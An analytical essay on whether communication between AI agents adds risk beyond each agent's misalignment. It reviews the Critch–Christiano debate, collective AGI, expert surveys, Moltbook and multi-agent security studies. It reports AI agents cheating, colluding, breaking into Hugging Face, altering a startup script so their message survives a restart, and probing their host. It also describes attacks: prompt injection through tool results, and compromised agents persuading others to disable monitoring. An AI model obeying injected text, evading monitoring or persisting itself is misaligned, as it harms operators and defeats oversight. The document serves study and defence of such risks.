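# The argument that communication between AI systems adds little risk beyond the misalignment of each one

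## What it means for AI systems to communicate, and what is in dispute

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Companies have begun to run agents in groups, and the agents in a group can usually pass information to one another. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this communication is itself a danger. Skeptics argue that it adds little risk, because problems among communicating agents come from particular agents being misaligned (doing things they should not do) or from ordinary security holes. Others argue that groups of agents have risks that people will miss if they work only on each agent alone.

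### Agents, principals and alignment

A present-day AI agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop that turns such a model into an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step using a tool such as a web browser or file system, and the model reads the outcome and plans again. What the agent reads in one round shapes what it does in the next. If it reads something that came from another agent, the other agent has influenced it, whether or not anyone intended this.

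An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Single-system alignment means that one AI system reliably does what it should, but the standard for what it should do might be the principal's wishes or everyone's good. Suppose a shop's pricing agent learns to keep prices high by matching the prices set by a rival's agent. The shop may be pleased, but its customers are paying too much. The agent is aligned with its principal's wishes and misaligned by the standard of everyone's good, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether "alignment" would have prevented the harm.

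In this dispute, communication means any passing of information between agents, and a channel is any route for it. Reid and colleagues count every link through which one agent affects another, including structured requests between programs, messages in ordinary English and files that both agents can read and write. Visible actions also count, since an agent that cuts a price on a public page informs every rival that watches the page. The definition has to be this wide because if an operator switches off messaging but leaves a shared folder in place, the agents still have a channel.

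### How agents communicate in 2026

The most orderly arrangement is a lead agent that gives work to sub-agents. Coding products already use sub-agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, argues in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents handle this arrangement well because the lead agent can treat a sub-agent as another tool that takes a prompt and returns a result. A single owner controls the arrangement and can record every exchange. Some customer-service systems are simpler still. A router agent passes a query to a specialist agent along with the full context, and often only one agent is active at a time.

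Agents with different owners also deal with each other, and each owner has less control over these exchanges. A customer's personal assistant, running on consumer software such as OpenClaw, may contact a company's service agent, and the company neither chose that assistant nor can inspect it. Reid and colleagues sort interactions between agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may have agreed on rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) describes parts of the internet filling up with agents that run social media accounts and talk to one another. Anthropic reports that agents have difficulty when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear ranking.

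Agents can also communicate without addressing each other, through traces they leave in a shared document, calendar or code repository (where programmers keep a project's files and their history). One agent edits a file, and another later reads it and acts on what it finds. Often nobody designed the shared place as a communication channel. *The AI robots have a secret message board* (Shapshak, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents turned a service for storing software packages into a message board.

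Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found in mid-2026 that most organisations with several agents had not deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding, though agents also met by chance in shared files. Both sides therefore rely largely on experiments and a handful of incidents. Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make agents' interactions with each other go well.

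### The warnings

The public is alarmed about AI systems talking to each other for several reasons. QOSHE's *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026) reproduces a Guardian column in which the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that "Artificial intelligence is en route to artificial life". His "Exhibit A" was Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another. Krueger's worry there is that the agents talk among themselves at all, with people left out.

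Satya Nitta, executive chair of the AI laboratory Emergence, worries that people can have every message between AI agents on file and still not follow the conversation. Emergence put agents into simulated towns, where they began to share phrases that nobody had taught them. One, "the ledger remembers", came up more than five thousand times as a reminder that the town kept a record of what everyone did. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports Nitta's conclusion that "observability is not the same thing as understandability". The article accepts that point but rejects the popular interpretation that the agents had invented a secret language. How communication among agents develops is still an open question, and Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduced a research platform for studying it.

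The statement that bears most directly on the dispute came from Eric Wallace, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who spoke at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 about the agents with the message board. Shapshak quotes Wallace as describing "almost this kind of Cambrian explosion in communication and intelligence". In some cases, Wallace added, working together made the models "far more capable than they could do by themselves". That is a claim about cause and effect: the same models, plus a channel, could do more. (The press was less restrained. Santos Paulo (2026), in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, told the story of the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a conspiracy.)

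Some warnings about groups of AI systems concern their number rather than their communication. Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warning in September 2026 of a swarm "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a botnet is a network of hijacked computers). According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the swarm would consist of AI agents. A swarm would probably need to coordinate, but in the quoted warning Amodei does not say how much of the danger would come from coordination and how much from having many capable agents loose at once. Agents can fail together without communicating. Reid and colleagues point out that when an organisation runs many copies of one agent, a single flaw appears identically in all of them.

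Skeptics usually reply that such episodes are less dramatic than they seem. When Moltbook caused a stir, for example, The Next Web's *When the machines started talking to each other* argued that the real problem was a misconfigured site that exposed users' private data.

### Three versions of the skeptical case

"Communication adds little" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

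The strongest version of the argument is that communication adds no risk at all, so the agents would do the same kind and amount of harm if they could not communicate. A single well-controlled experiment in which removing the communication channel reduced the harm would refute it.

The amplifier claim is more careful. It holds that communication can make harm more frequent, larger or faster, but only if there is a fault in some agent (or in the software around it) to amplify. On this view, harm is a fault multiplied by a gain. If an agent cheats on 5% of its tasks and a channel multiplies that by four, the result is 20%, but if the agent never cheats, the result is still zero. Harm among agents with no fault to multiply would refute this claim, but an experiment in which the channel makes an existing fault much worse would not.

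Natalie Shapira and colleagues, who spent two weeks attacking a set of interacting agents to find their weaknesses, take the opposing view. They wrote in *Agents of Chaos* that "individual failures compound and qualitatively new failure modes emerge". Someone who holds the amplifier claim can accept that failures compound, but disputes that new kinds emerge. Reid and colleagues take a position in between, writing that many of the failures in their catalogue spread or magnify the failures of single agents, but some do not. Anthropic's conclusion that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level" also goes against the skeptics.

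The priority claim is that communication adds some risk, perhaps even a new kind, but too little to justify a research programme or a set of rules of its own. The argument for it is that work on making agents behave well helps wherever those agents are used, including where they work alone, while work on channels helps only where there are channels. Opponents answer that operators can log, limit or cut a channel today, whereas nobody yet knows how to build an agent that reliably does what it should. Evidence that communication adds some risk can't settle this without estimates of how much it adds and how much effort each approach takes.

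The priority claim is independent of the amplifier claim. Someone could believe that communication only amplifies existing faults and still want a great deal of work on it, because it amplifies them enormously. Someone else could accept that groups have faults of their own but think those faults are too rare to be worth working on.

### Two tests

Two experiments, real or imagined, help to sort the evidence. In the channel test, the experimenter removes the agents' means of communicating without changing the agents themselves, and checks whether the harm falls. In the alignment test, the experimenter keeps the channel but makes each agent aligned, and checks whether the harm disappears.

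Both tests are hard to run. The channel test must use the same models, instructions, tools and computing budget with and without the channel, or other differences could explain the result. It must also remove every route the agents could use to communicate, including shared folders and public price lists. If the agents need the channel to do their work, harm may fall only because they finish less of it, so the test should measure harm per finished task. The alignment test is harder still, because no one can supply a perfectly aligned agent. Experimenters have to use stand-ins, such as a newer model or better instructions, and say whether "aligned" refers to the principal's wishes or to everyone's good.

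Suppose, to take an invented case, that two agents each do 1,000 tasks. Working alone, each cheats on 5% of them. When the two can share tricks, each cheats on 20%. Suppose too that a corrected agent never cheats, whatever it reads. The number of tasks on which the pair cheats is then:

| | Channel open | Channel removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents as they are | 400 | 100 |
| Agents corrected | 0 | 0 |

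Both the channel test and the alignment test come out "yes." Removing the channel cuts the cheating from 400 tasks to 100, so an opponent of the skeptics can truthfully report that communication accounts for three quarters of the harm. Correcting the agents while leaving the channel fully open cuts it from 400 to zero, so a skeptic can truthfully report that misalignment accounts for all of it. These shares add up to more than the whole because 300 of the cheats needed both an agent willing to cheat and a trick that it got from the other agent. Removing either cause prevents all 300, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two causes, and neither side's result refutes the other's.

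The example refutes the zero claim but does not weaken the amplifier claim. A harm would count against the amplifier claim if removing the communication channel reduced it but correcting the agents left it in place. The skeptics' best case is a harm that persists without the channel and disappears once the agents are corrected. If neither change affects the harm, the cause is probably something else, such as a badly secured server.

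Real agents fall between the two rows of the table, improved but not fully corrected, and for them the simple multiplication may fail. Suppose a hundred agents share a message board, each has an independent 5% chance of discovering a certain trick, and any agent that discovers it posts it. The chance that the trick reaches the board is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the developer makes each agent ten times less likely to discover the trick, the chance is still 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Because one discovery is enough to share the trick with every agent, a tenfold improvement in each agent produces much less than a tenfold improvement in the group.

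That calculation assumes that the other agents use the trick once they have read it. An agent's willingness to use a trick is a separate trait from its tendency to find one, and a tester who watches one agent at a time, without showing it any tricks, will never observe that willingness. Shapira and colleagues criticize most existing safety evaluations for looking at agents singly. A skeptic can reply that the willingness was already a fault in the individual agent, and that a better test of a single agent, with the trick planted in its reading, would have exposed it. The reply is fair, but it broadens the meaning of "aligned". If "aligned" means behaving well whatever other agents send, the alignment test can hardly come out "no", and the skeptics are right by definition. For the test to be informative, the experimenter has to define "aligned" before the agents interact.

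## The claim that aligning each system is enough

In 2021, AI researcher Andrew Critch published stories in which large numbers of AI systems, none of which intend harm, together make the Earth unlivable for people. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that things go wrong in the stories because the individual systems are misaligned. Neither was writing specifically about messages between agents. But if Christiano is right about an economy of interacting AI systems, the same reasoning should apply to a few hundred agents with a message board.

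### The production web

In Critch's story, companies buy AI software to assist their managers, and the software gradually takes over the management. The closer a company comes to full automation, the faster it works and the more deals it can negotiate. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin trading with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given raw materials, some 3D printers and electricity, join them. These companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

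Board members increasingly struggle to tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone is certain that the companies are working against human survival, nobody can stop them, because their facilities are everywhere, well defended and involved in meeting people's basic needs. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

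Critch puts much of the blame on competitive pressure to produce. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning roughly that it would unfold the same way whichever agents took part. A company that slowed down to protect people would lose business to one that did not, so replacing a bad manager with a good one would change little.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano wrote that the stories would "basically be resolved" if single-single alignment worked well, meaning that each AI was well aligned with its own user. The systems in the story plainly are not aligned in this way. Critch describes their true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software boom. When Christiano pointed out that this amounts to calling the firms misaligned, Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned"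 but was happy to accept Christiano's word.

Christiano then argued that a properly aligned company in the same world would also automate, trade inside the web and produce about as efficiently as it could. But how much a company produces does not determine what happens to the proceeds, and he could not see where an aligned company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. If oxygen were running out, AI managers who cared about those shareholders would presumably work as hard to secure oxygen as they did to secure electricity. He added that people already compete and trade under pressure to produce, and that most of what they make eventually turns into things people want.

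Christiano pressed Critch to describe the decisions of an aligned chief executive at the moment when the company stops benefiting humanity. If an aligned executive has handed control to an unaligned successor, the problem is ordinary misalignment. If the executive still wants to benefit people, but any company that does so loses to its rivals, then the cost of looking after people must be large enough to decide the competition. Christiano thinks that cost is very small, even over cosmological time.

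How small the burden of being careful has to be depends on how fast the companies grow. As an invented example, suppose careless companies double in size every year, while careful companies start out equally large but grow by 98% a year. After twenty years, the careful ones still hold about 45% of the total. If being careful cuts their growth to 50% a year, they hold about 0.3%. Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but disagreed about the early years, when he expects companies that care only about acquiring resources to pull ahead quickly.

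Christiano's other main claim was that coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems is very similar to coordination among humans. If so, improving existing human institutions is generally more useful than working on specialised fields such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which researchers train several AI systems together by trial and error. He thought it worthwhile to use AI to help people reach good agreements, and he accepted that competition could end in war, but he objected to treating cooperation as *the* problem. The people in Critch's story trade alignment for other advantages, and every bad outcome seems to require that trade, so anything that makes alignment easier or better improves the choices they will make. This is close to the priority claim, that communication between agents deserves less effort than the agents themselves.

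### Critch's answer

Critch objected to treating "aligned" as a yes-or-no property. He pointed out that 1 raised to the millionth power is 1, while 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). So if a million decisions all had to go right, and each independently had a 99.99% chance, failure would be practically certain. To have even odds of success, each decision would need to be about 99.99993% reliable.

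The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a single bad decision would cause disaster and that nobody would repair the damage. Companies often survive bad decisions. Even where these assumptions hold, the obvious response is to make each system more reliable, as Christiano recommends. The calculation is a stronger objection to the phrase "reasonably aligned", since a level of reliability that is fine for one assistant may be far too low for a million interacting ones.

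Critch's stronger point was about incentives. He expects companies to deploy AI once it is reliable enough to "optimize unilaterally for the benefits of the stakeholders of each system", which is well short of reliable enough to keep a shared world habitable. On this view, companies will pay for single-single alignment only until it gives them a competitive advantage.

He also gave the example Christiano had asked for, involving a chief executive. A company's board has already told its automated chief executive to act much faster because rival companies are doing the same. The executive obeys, but it no longer has time to check each decision with the board, so it makes many trade-offs that the board wishes nobody had to make. Every other board is in the same position, and all of them would prefer to slow down together but have failed to agree on it. Each AI closely follows its principal's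 wishes, yet the result is bad for everyone, including the principals.

This story is better than the original, and it shows that a board can have an obedient AI and still not get what it wants. But the failure is in a negotiation between human boards, which fits Christiano's view that the coordination problem is mostly the familiar human one. Another participant in the discussion gave a further reason that obedience may not bring benefit. Companies in practice try to raise their share price, and a shareholder can gain from a rising price while the company poisons the town where the shareholder lives. An AI that perfectly served the company's measure of success would do nothing to stop the poisoning.

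Critch argued that people are failing to cooperate *on alignment* and need to be good at both cooperation and alignment. He denied that cooperation itself is the problem. He wanted more work on bargaining, fairness and transparency between AI systems, along with ordinary human measures such as talking to governments. His view therefore seems to offer little support for opposing communication between agents. The boards in his story fail because they cannot reach an agreement, and under his remedy their AI systems would negotiate with each other more than they do now.

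### The premises

When skeptics extend Christiano's reasoning to agents that exchange messages, it becomes an argument with five premises. Each has its own opponents.

1. *An agent that does what it should when it works alone will still do so when other agents write to it.* Researchers who study whether agents make one another behave worse are testing this.
2. *If every agent does what it should, the group does no serious harm.* Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) rejects this premise in one line: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." People who think that groups have faults their members lack agree, and some cases of collusion may be examples.
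3. *Whatever harm remains comes from ordinary security flaws.* The opposing view is that connecting agents creates security problems that ordinary software does not have.
4. *When some agent does misbehave, communication makes the harm only moderately worse.* Two disputes bear on this one: whether a group can do more than a single agent with the same resources, and whether failures can spread faster than people can respond.
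5. *Effort spent on making each agent behave well prevents more harm than the same effort spent on channels.* Critch's prediction about thresholds is an attack on this premise, because it implies that companies will stop paying for alignment too early.

The amplifier claim, that communication can enlarge a fault but cannot substitute for one, needs only premises 1 to 3. Premises 4 and 5 support the priority claim. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is hard to assign to either side, partly because it involved both a break-in and a message board and so bears on both premises 3 and 4.

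### Copies of one model

Many of the groups of AI systems that worry people consist of copies of the same model. Skeptics argue that "conspiracy" is a misleading word for such copies misbehaving together, because conspirators are separate parties who must find one another, discover a common interest and agree on a plan. Copies already share whatever flaws training left in them. On this view, they are one misaligned system running in many places, and the remedy is to fix that system.

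Richard Ngo explains in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* why such groups are likely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) A company that has trained an AGI will have strong incentives to run many copies of it to get more work done. If the work involves producing knowledge, the copies will be more efficient if they can share what they learn. Ngo expects the result to be a group of AGIs that people could also think of as a single "collective AGI".

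The chance of a joint failure depends heavily on whether the agents are copies. Suppose any given model has a 5% chance of carrying a hidden bad goal. The chance that ten independently developed models all carry one is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The chance that ten copies of one model all carry it is 5%. Groups of copies are therefore much more dangerous than groups of independently developed models, but the extra danger comes from copying and would exist even if the ten never communicated. Copying also makes the skeptics' remedy of aligning each system more attractive, because a developer who finds and removes the goal in one copy removes it from all of them.

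Ngo pointed out one limit of the argument in a discussion under the list. He wrote that a developer might be confident that an AI is not working against people without being confident that the same is true of 1,000 copies working together. A test of one copy covers the parameters that all the copies share, but not the situations that arise only when a thousand of them pass work to one another. Copies can also differ in practice, since each reads different material and may take instructions from a different principal. For example, two copies of one model can be told to beat each other in a negotiation.

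Ngo's analogy for the collective helps the skeptics' case less than the idea itself does. He wrote that, from a chimpanzee's point of view, the trouble with humans was that millions of them passed on what they learned and became far more intelligent as a group, not that any single human was clever enough to take over the world. Sharing gave humans much of their power, whether or not it also gave them bad goals. If AI collectives are similar, the analogy counts more strongly against premise 4 than against premise 2.

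### Agents that refuse, report or repair

A harmful group plan needs members to carry it out, and well-aligned agents would not go along with it. Christiano made this argument about the production web, asking why an aligned chief executive would not discuss the situation openly with the board. He reasoned that the company would be heading for an outcome catastrophic by its own standards, so it should be happy to explain the problem and ask for human help.

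If the agents decide independently, large groups ought to be bad at keeping secrets. If a harmful plan involves ten agents and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. With thirty agents, it is about 1 in 44,000. This can work even if alignment is far from perfect, but the agents must have a way to report to people.

This argument is in tension with the argument from copies. If thirty copies of a model tend to make the same judgement in the same situation, they offer little more protection than one, because either nearly all of them will see something wrong with the plan or nearly none will. A skeptic who says that copies fail together because they are alike needs a further argument for why one of them would judge independently and speak up. Mixing models from different developers would help with reporting, but it would also mean aligning several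 kinds of system.

Agents can also report a problem only if they notice it. In Critch's story, no one proposes to use up the oxygen. Each company makes a series of ordinary deals, and an honest AI manager who examined any one of them might find nothing wrong. Christiano acknowledged that the aligned systems taking part, like people, might not notice the process, but he found it hard to say why they wouldn't without a clearer account of how it works.

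Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, extended the argument in the same discussion. If people had AI systems that were aligned with them but poor at cooperating, they could ask those systems to design better cooperators. The systems would also have their own reasons to change, since becoming more cooperative is worthwhile if there is even a small chance that others will do the same. Kosoy thought it plausible that solving single-single alignment would therefore solve most of the cooperation problem too, but she wanted much more research before relying on this.

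Her argument is probably the most ambitious on the skeptical side, because it accepts that groups can fail and claims that aligned members will fix the failure. But they would have to fix it before the damage is done, and a group may do its damage in a week when repairing itself would take a month. The automated executives in Critch's scenario already move too fast to consult their own boards.

### Accepting collectives without changing the research

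Ngo argues for the idea of a collective AGI, in which AI arrives as a large group of systems, but wrote that he did not currently believe this should significantly change alignment research. He allowed that further thought might turn up some ways in which it should.

Ngo's list contains eight claims, four about training AI systems together and four about deploying them, and he does not endorse them all. One of the deployment claims, from Critch, is that poor coordination among deployed AGIs is a major source of existential risk even when each is aligned with its user. Ngo remarked that he had seen little compelling explanation of why interactions between many aligned AIs might be catastrophic. A reader replied that human states have nearly started a nuclear war several times, and that AIs aligned with rival humans could be in much the same position with more powerful weapons. The reply is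 awkward for Christiano because the reader accepts that AI coordination would resemble human coordination and points out how close human coordination has come to failing.

Another commenter argued that none of the four deployment claims should move technical alignment research away from single systems. The commenter defined alignment as ensuring that your AI is not working against you, and saw the claims as reasons for people in AI governance to think about many systems, as they always had. If engineered pathogens turned out to be a bigger danger than AGI, the commenter said, that would be a reason for some people to switch to biosecurity, not to redefine alignment to include pathogens. Ngo agreed with much of this and reworded the post.

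The commenter's definition makes coordination failures the responsibility of a different group of specialists, who still have to deal with them. It does clear up a confusion, though, because skeptics sometimes conclude that a problem is not serious merely because it is not an alignment problem.

Threats are a problem that falls between the two fields. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, who study how AI could cause suffering on a large scale, worry about AGIs that threaten one another. A threat targets what its victim cares about, so a threat against an AI that cares about people is likely to be a threat to harm people. Ngo conceded that preventing AIs from making such threats is part of alignment, while preventing aligned AIs from being easy to threaten is not. A skeptic can still say that some party to the threat must be behaving badly, but that party might be an AI faithfully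 serving a ruthless principal.

Kosoy, who agreed with Christiano about the production web, also named technical problems that arise only when there are several AIs. Systems aligned with different users can get stuck in one outcome when all the users would prefer another, as when fishing fleets empty a sea. Better design might prevent this. Aligned systems may also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so researchers need forms of alignment that reduce capability very little. Solving this second problem still means working on individual systems, but to a more demanding standard.

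### What surveyed experts think

The amplifier claim has at least some support among specialists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

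For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. One of the 24 categories was "multi-agent risks", which covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security vulnerabilities among interacting systems. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in it.

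The top five risks for severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them. They were also not among the five that the whole panel most often chose as a top concern, or the five that still had a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe after mitigation.

Misalignment is missing from the same three lists, so the low placement of multi-agent risks cannot show that they are a mere by-product of misalignment. The panel gave misalignment a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 with mitigations in place. The placement is also only relatively low, since the experts put all 24 risks above 5% even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities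 than skilled forecasters do.

The written comments are more useful here than the rankings. One expert made almost exactly the amplifier claim, writing that multi-agent systems make many other AI risks worse and are "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. The expert argued that transparency and interpretability can deal with agents inventing their own languages, and that the answer to agents coordinating cyberattacks is proper controls on the deployed systems.

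The catalyst comment is also a single anonymous one, and others in the study disagree with it. One expert feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents too heavily to switch them off, and then lose track of them as they behaved together in ways no one had foreseen. Another worried less about the first AGI suddenly taking off than about many coordinated systems whose speed and division of labour would exceed human control. A third wrote that agents pursuing conflicting goals could produce outcomes that isolated technical fixes would not correct. All four comments are predictions rather than findings.

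If the catalyst expert is right, the survey's categories will tend to understate multi-agent risks. An expert who expects agents to cooperate on hacking may count the damage under cyberattacks, leaving less to count under multi-agent risks. A catalyst could therefore have a modest score itself while adding to the scores of half a dozen other risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories overlap or interact, although the survey labels each one separately.

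The survey also lends some support to Critch. MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that some risks persist because companies or countries compete, and that guardrails on AI models alone may not be enough to deal with them. It mentions competition policy and labour protections as possible additions. Both are ways to change the incentives that companies face, and Critch attributed the failure of his obedient chief executives to those incentives.

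None of this shows where researchers should put their effort, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks would be easiest to reduce. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, did account for this by multiplying each research area's importance by its tractability. Work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked high, which *Expert Survey* interprets as a sign of growing concern about "a new vector of risk".

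## The claim that the rest is ordinary software security

The third premise of the skeptical case is that once every agent behaves well, any remaining harm comes from ordinary security flaws. On this view, a message from another agent is untrusted input, like the text a stranger types into a form on a website, and engineers have handled untrusted input for decades. They isolate risky programs so that a failure in one can't damage the rest of the machine. They give each program only the permissions its job requires (least privilege), authenticate the sender of each message, and keep logs to work out afterwards what went wrong. If the same remedies work for agents, communication between them needs careful engineering but no new theory.

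### How a message can take over an agent

The main attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text into an agent's input and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the owner's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell instructions from material it is supposed to work on. An agent asked to summarise a web page may obey a command hidden in the page.

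Messages between agents can carry such commands too. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) give the example of a group of six agents, one of which checks that documents follow the rules. When this agent looks something up, the result contains a planted instruction to approve every request. The agent sends its approval to the coordinating agent, which passes it on without rechecking it. The attacker has reached only one agent directly, but the whole system acts on the false approval.

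Paul and Nandy built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, ran it on three models from 2024, and attacked it in 14 ways with 50 attempts at each. They then added defences much like those on the skeptics' list. Agents had to sign their messages, filters checked each agent's inputs and outputs, each agent could use only the tools for its role, and a monitor looked for unusual traffic. The attacks' success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, and the defences added less than a quarter of a second to a job that took about five seconds.

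This is good evidence that the known remedies help, but 4.2% of the attacks still succeeded. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them more than 85% of the time. Signatures prove which agent sent a message, but an agent compromised by an injection will still sign its bad messages.

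### Moltbook

David Krueger called Moltbook "Exhibit A" for alarm, but skeptics have used it at least as much. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the site in late January 2026 as a kind of Reddit where AI agents could post and people could only watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that operates an agent on its owner's computer. Within days, accounts on the site had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, posted about overthrowing humans and discussed a private language. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, was also impressed at first, but later called the site a "dumpster fire".

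People turned out to be behind much of the alarming material. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that is very worried about AI, looked into three viral posts in which agents seemed to seek private communication. Stewart found that one post may never have existed and that the other two came from accounts linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI.

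The site was also poorly secured. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found secret access keys in the web page's code, where any visitor could read them. Gal Nagli of Wiz could pose as any agent, edit any post, and read owners' email addresses and private messages between agents. The site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database. Nagli had told his own agent to register a million accounts, so his test may account for most of the agents the site claimed.

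Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity was autonomous. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena to their origins, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

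The method is ingenious, but irregular posting doesn't prove that a person was typing. An agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night would also post irregularly. Li's best supporting evidence is from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. That links irregular timing to attentive owners, though an attentive owner need not have written the posts. Promotional language, which ought to be another sign of human involvement, was no more common among the irregular accounts. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different kinds of influence, but it could also mean that timing is a poor indicator of whether a person was involved.

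Two other studies also leave the question open. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the busiest account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes, which a person is unlikely to have done by hand. Some of Moltbook was certainly automated, but nobody can say exactly how much.

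### Role play with real tools

Skeptics also discount the posts that agents did write. Brown asks whether the bots weren't "just responding to prompts from one another", much as they respond to people. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026), in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, call the conversations interactive fiction at best. A model trained on Reddit will answer a Reddit-like post with a Reddit-like reply, and they argue that readers see "emergence" in this because they expect to. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, made a similar point to the Associated Press. The models were trained on plenty of science fiction about AI, so asking them to post on a site for AIs will naturally bring out the genre's clichés.

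I find no reason to resist this as an account of why the posts looked the way they did.

The argument is weaker when applied to safety, because a command can work whether or not its sender means it. Brown concedes that AI tools are often connected to other software and could prompt one another to use it. OpenClaw agents, for example, could manage files on their owners' computers and connect to messaging apps. Li also cites a finding by the Simula Research Laboratory that 2.6% of Moltbook's content contained prompt injections, so some users were already trying to control the agents that read the site.

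In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an ideology of AI dominance and a drive to spread it. In some groups running Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the other agents dropped their work and began writing about a "Sovereign Network" in the style of bad science fiction. They also altered a startup script so that the message would survive a restart, and in one trial out of 20 an agent sent commands to probe the system hosting it. None of this did real damage, but the agents did change real files in their test environment.

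### Free text and trusted peers

A strict input format can protect an ordinary program. If a shop's server expects a quantity, it can reject anything except a whole number from 1 to 100, however the request is worded. An agent can't be this strict about everything it reads, because people use agents to handle requests that nobody anticipated. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how a compromised agent can exploit this by persuading a more privileged agent to change permissions or turn off monitoring, since trust between agents depends on natural language instead of strict message types or fixed access lists.

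Agents may also comply more readily with each other than with people. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make 18 models install malicious software in three ways. A direct request worked on 17 of them, and instructions hidden in a document worked on 15. In the third, one agent read the document and asked a second agent, which could run commands, to carry out the instructions. All 18 models complied, including the three that had resisted the document attack.

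Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety checks to requests from other AI systems, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. They counted a model as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 attempts succeeded, so the results don't show how often each route worked. More importantly, the second agent's only job was to execute whatever the first one sent, and it received the bare command without the suspicious text around it. It may have complied because of that role rather than because the command came from an AI. A cleaner test would send the same bare command to the same agent but attribute it to a person.

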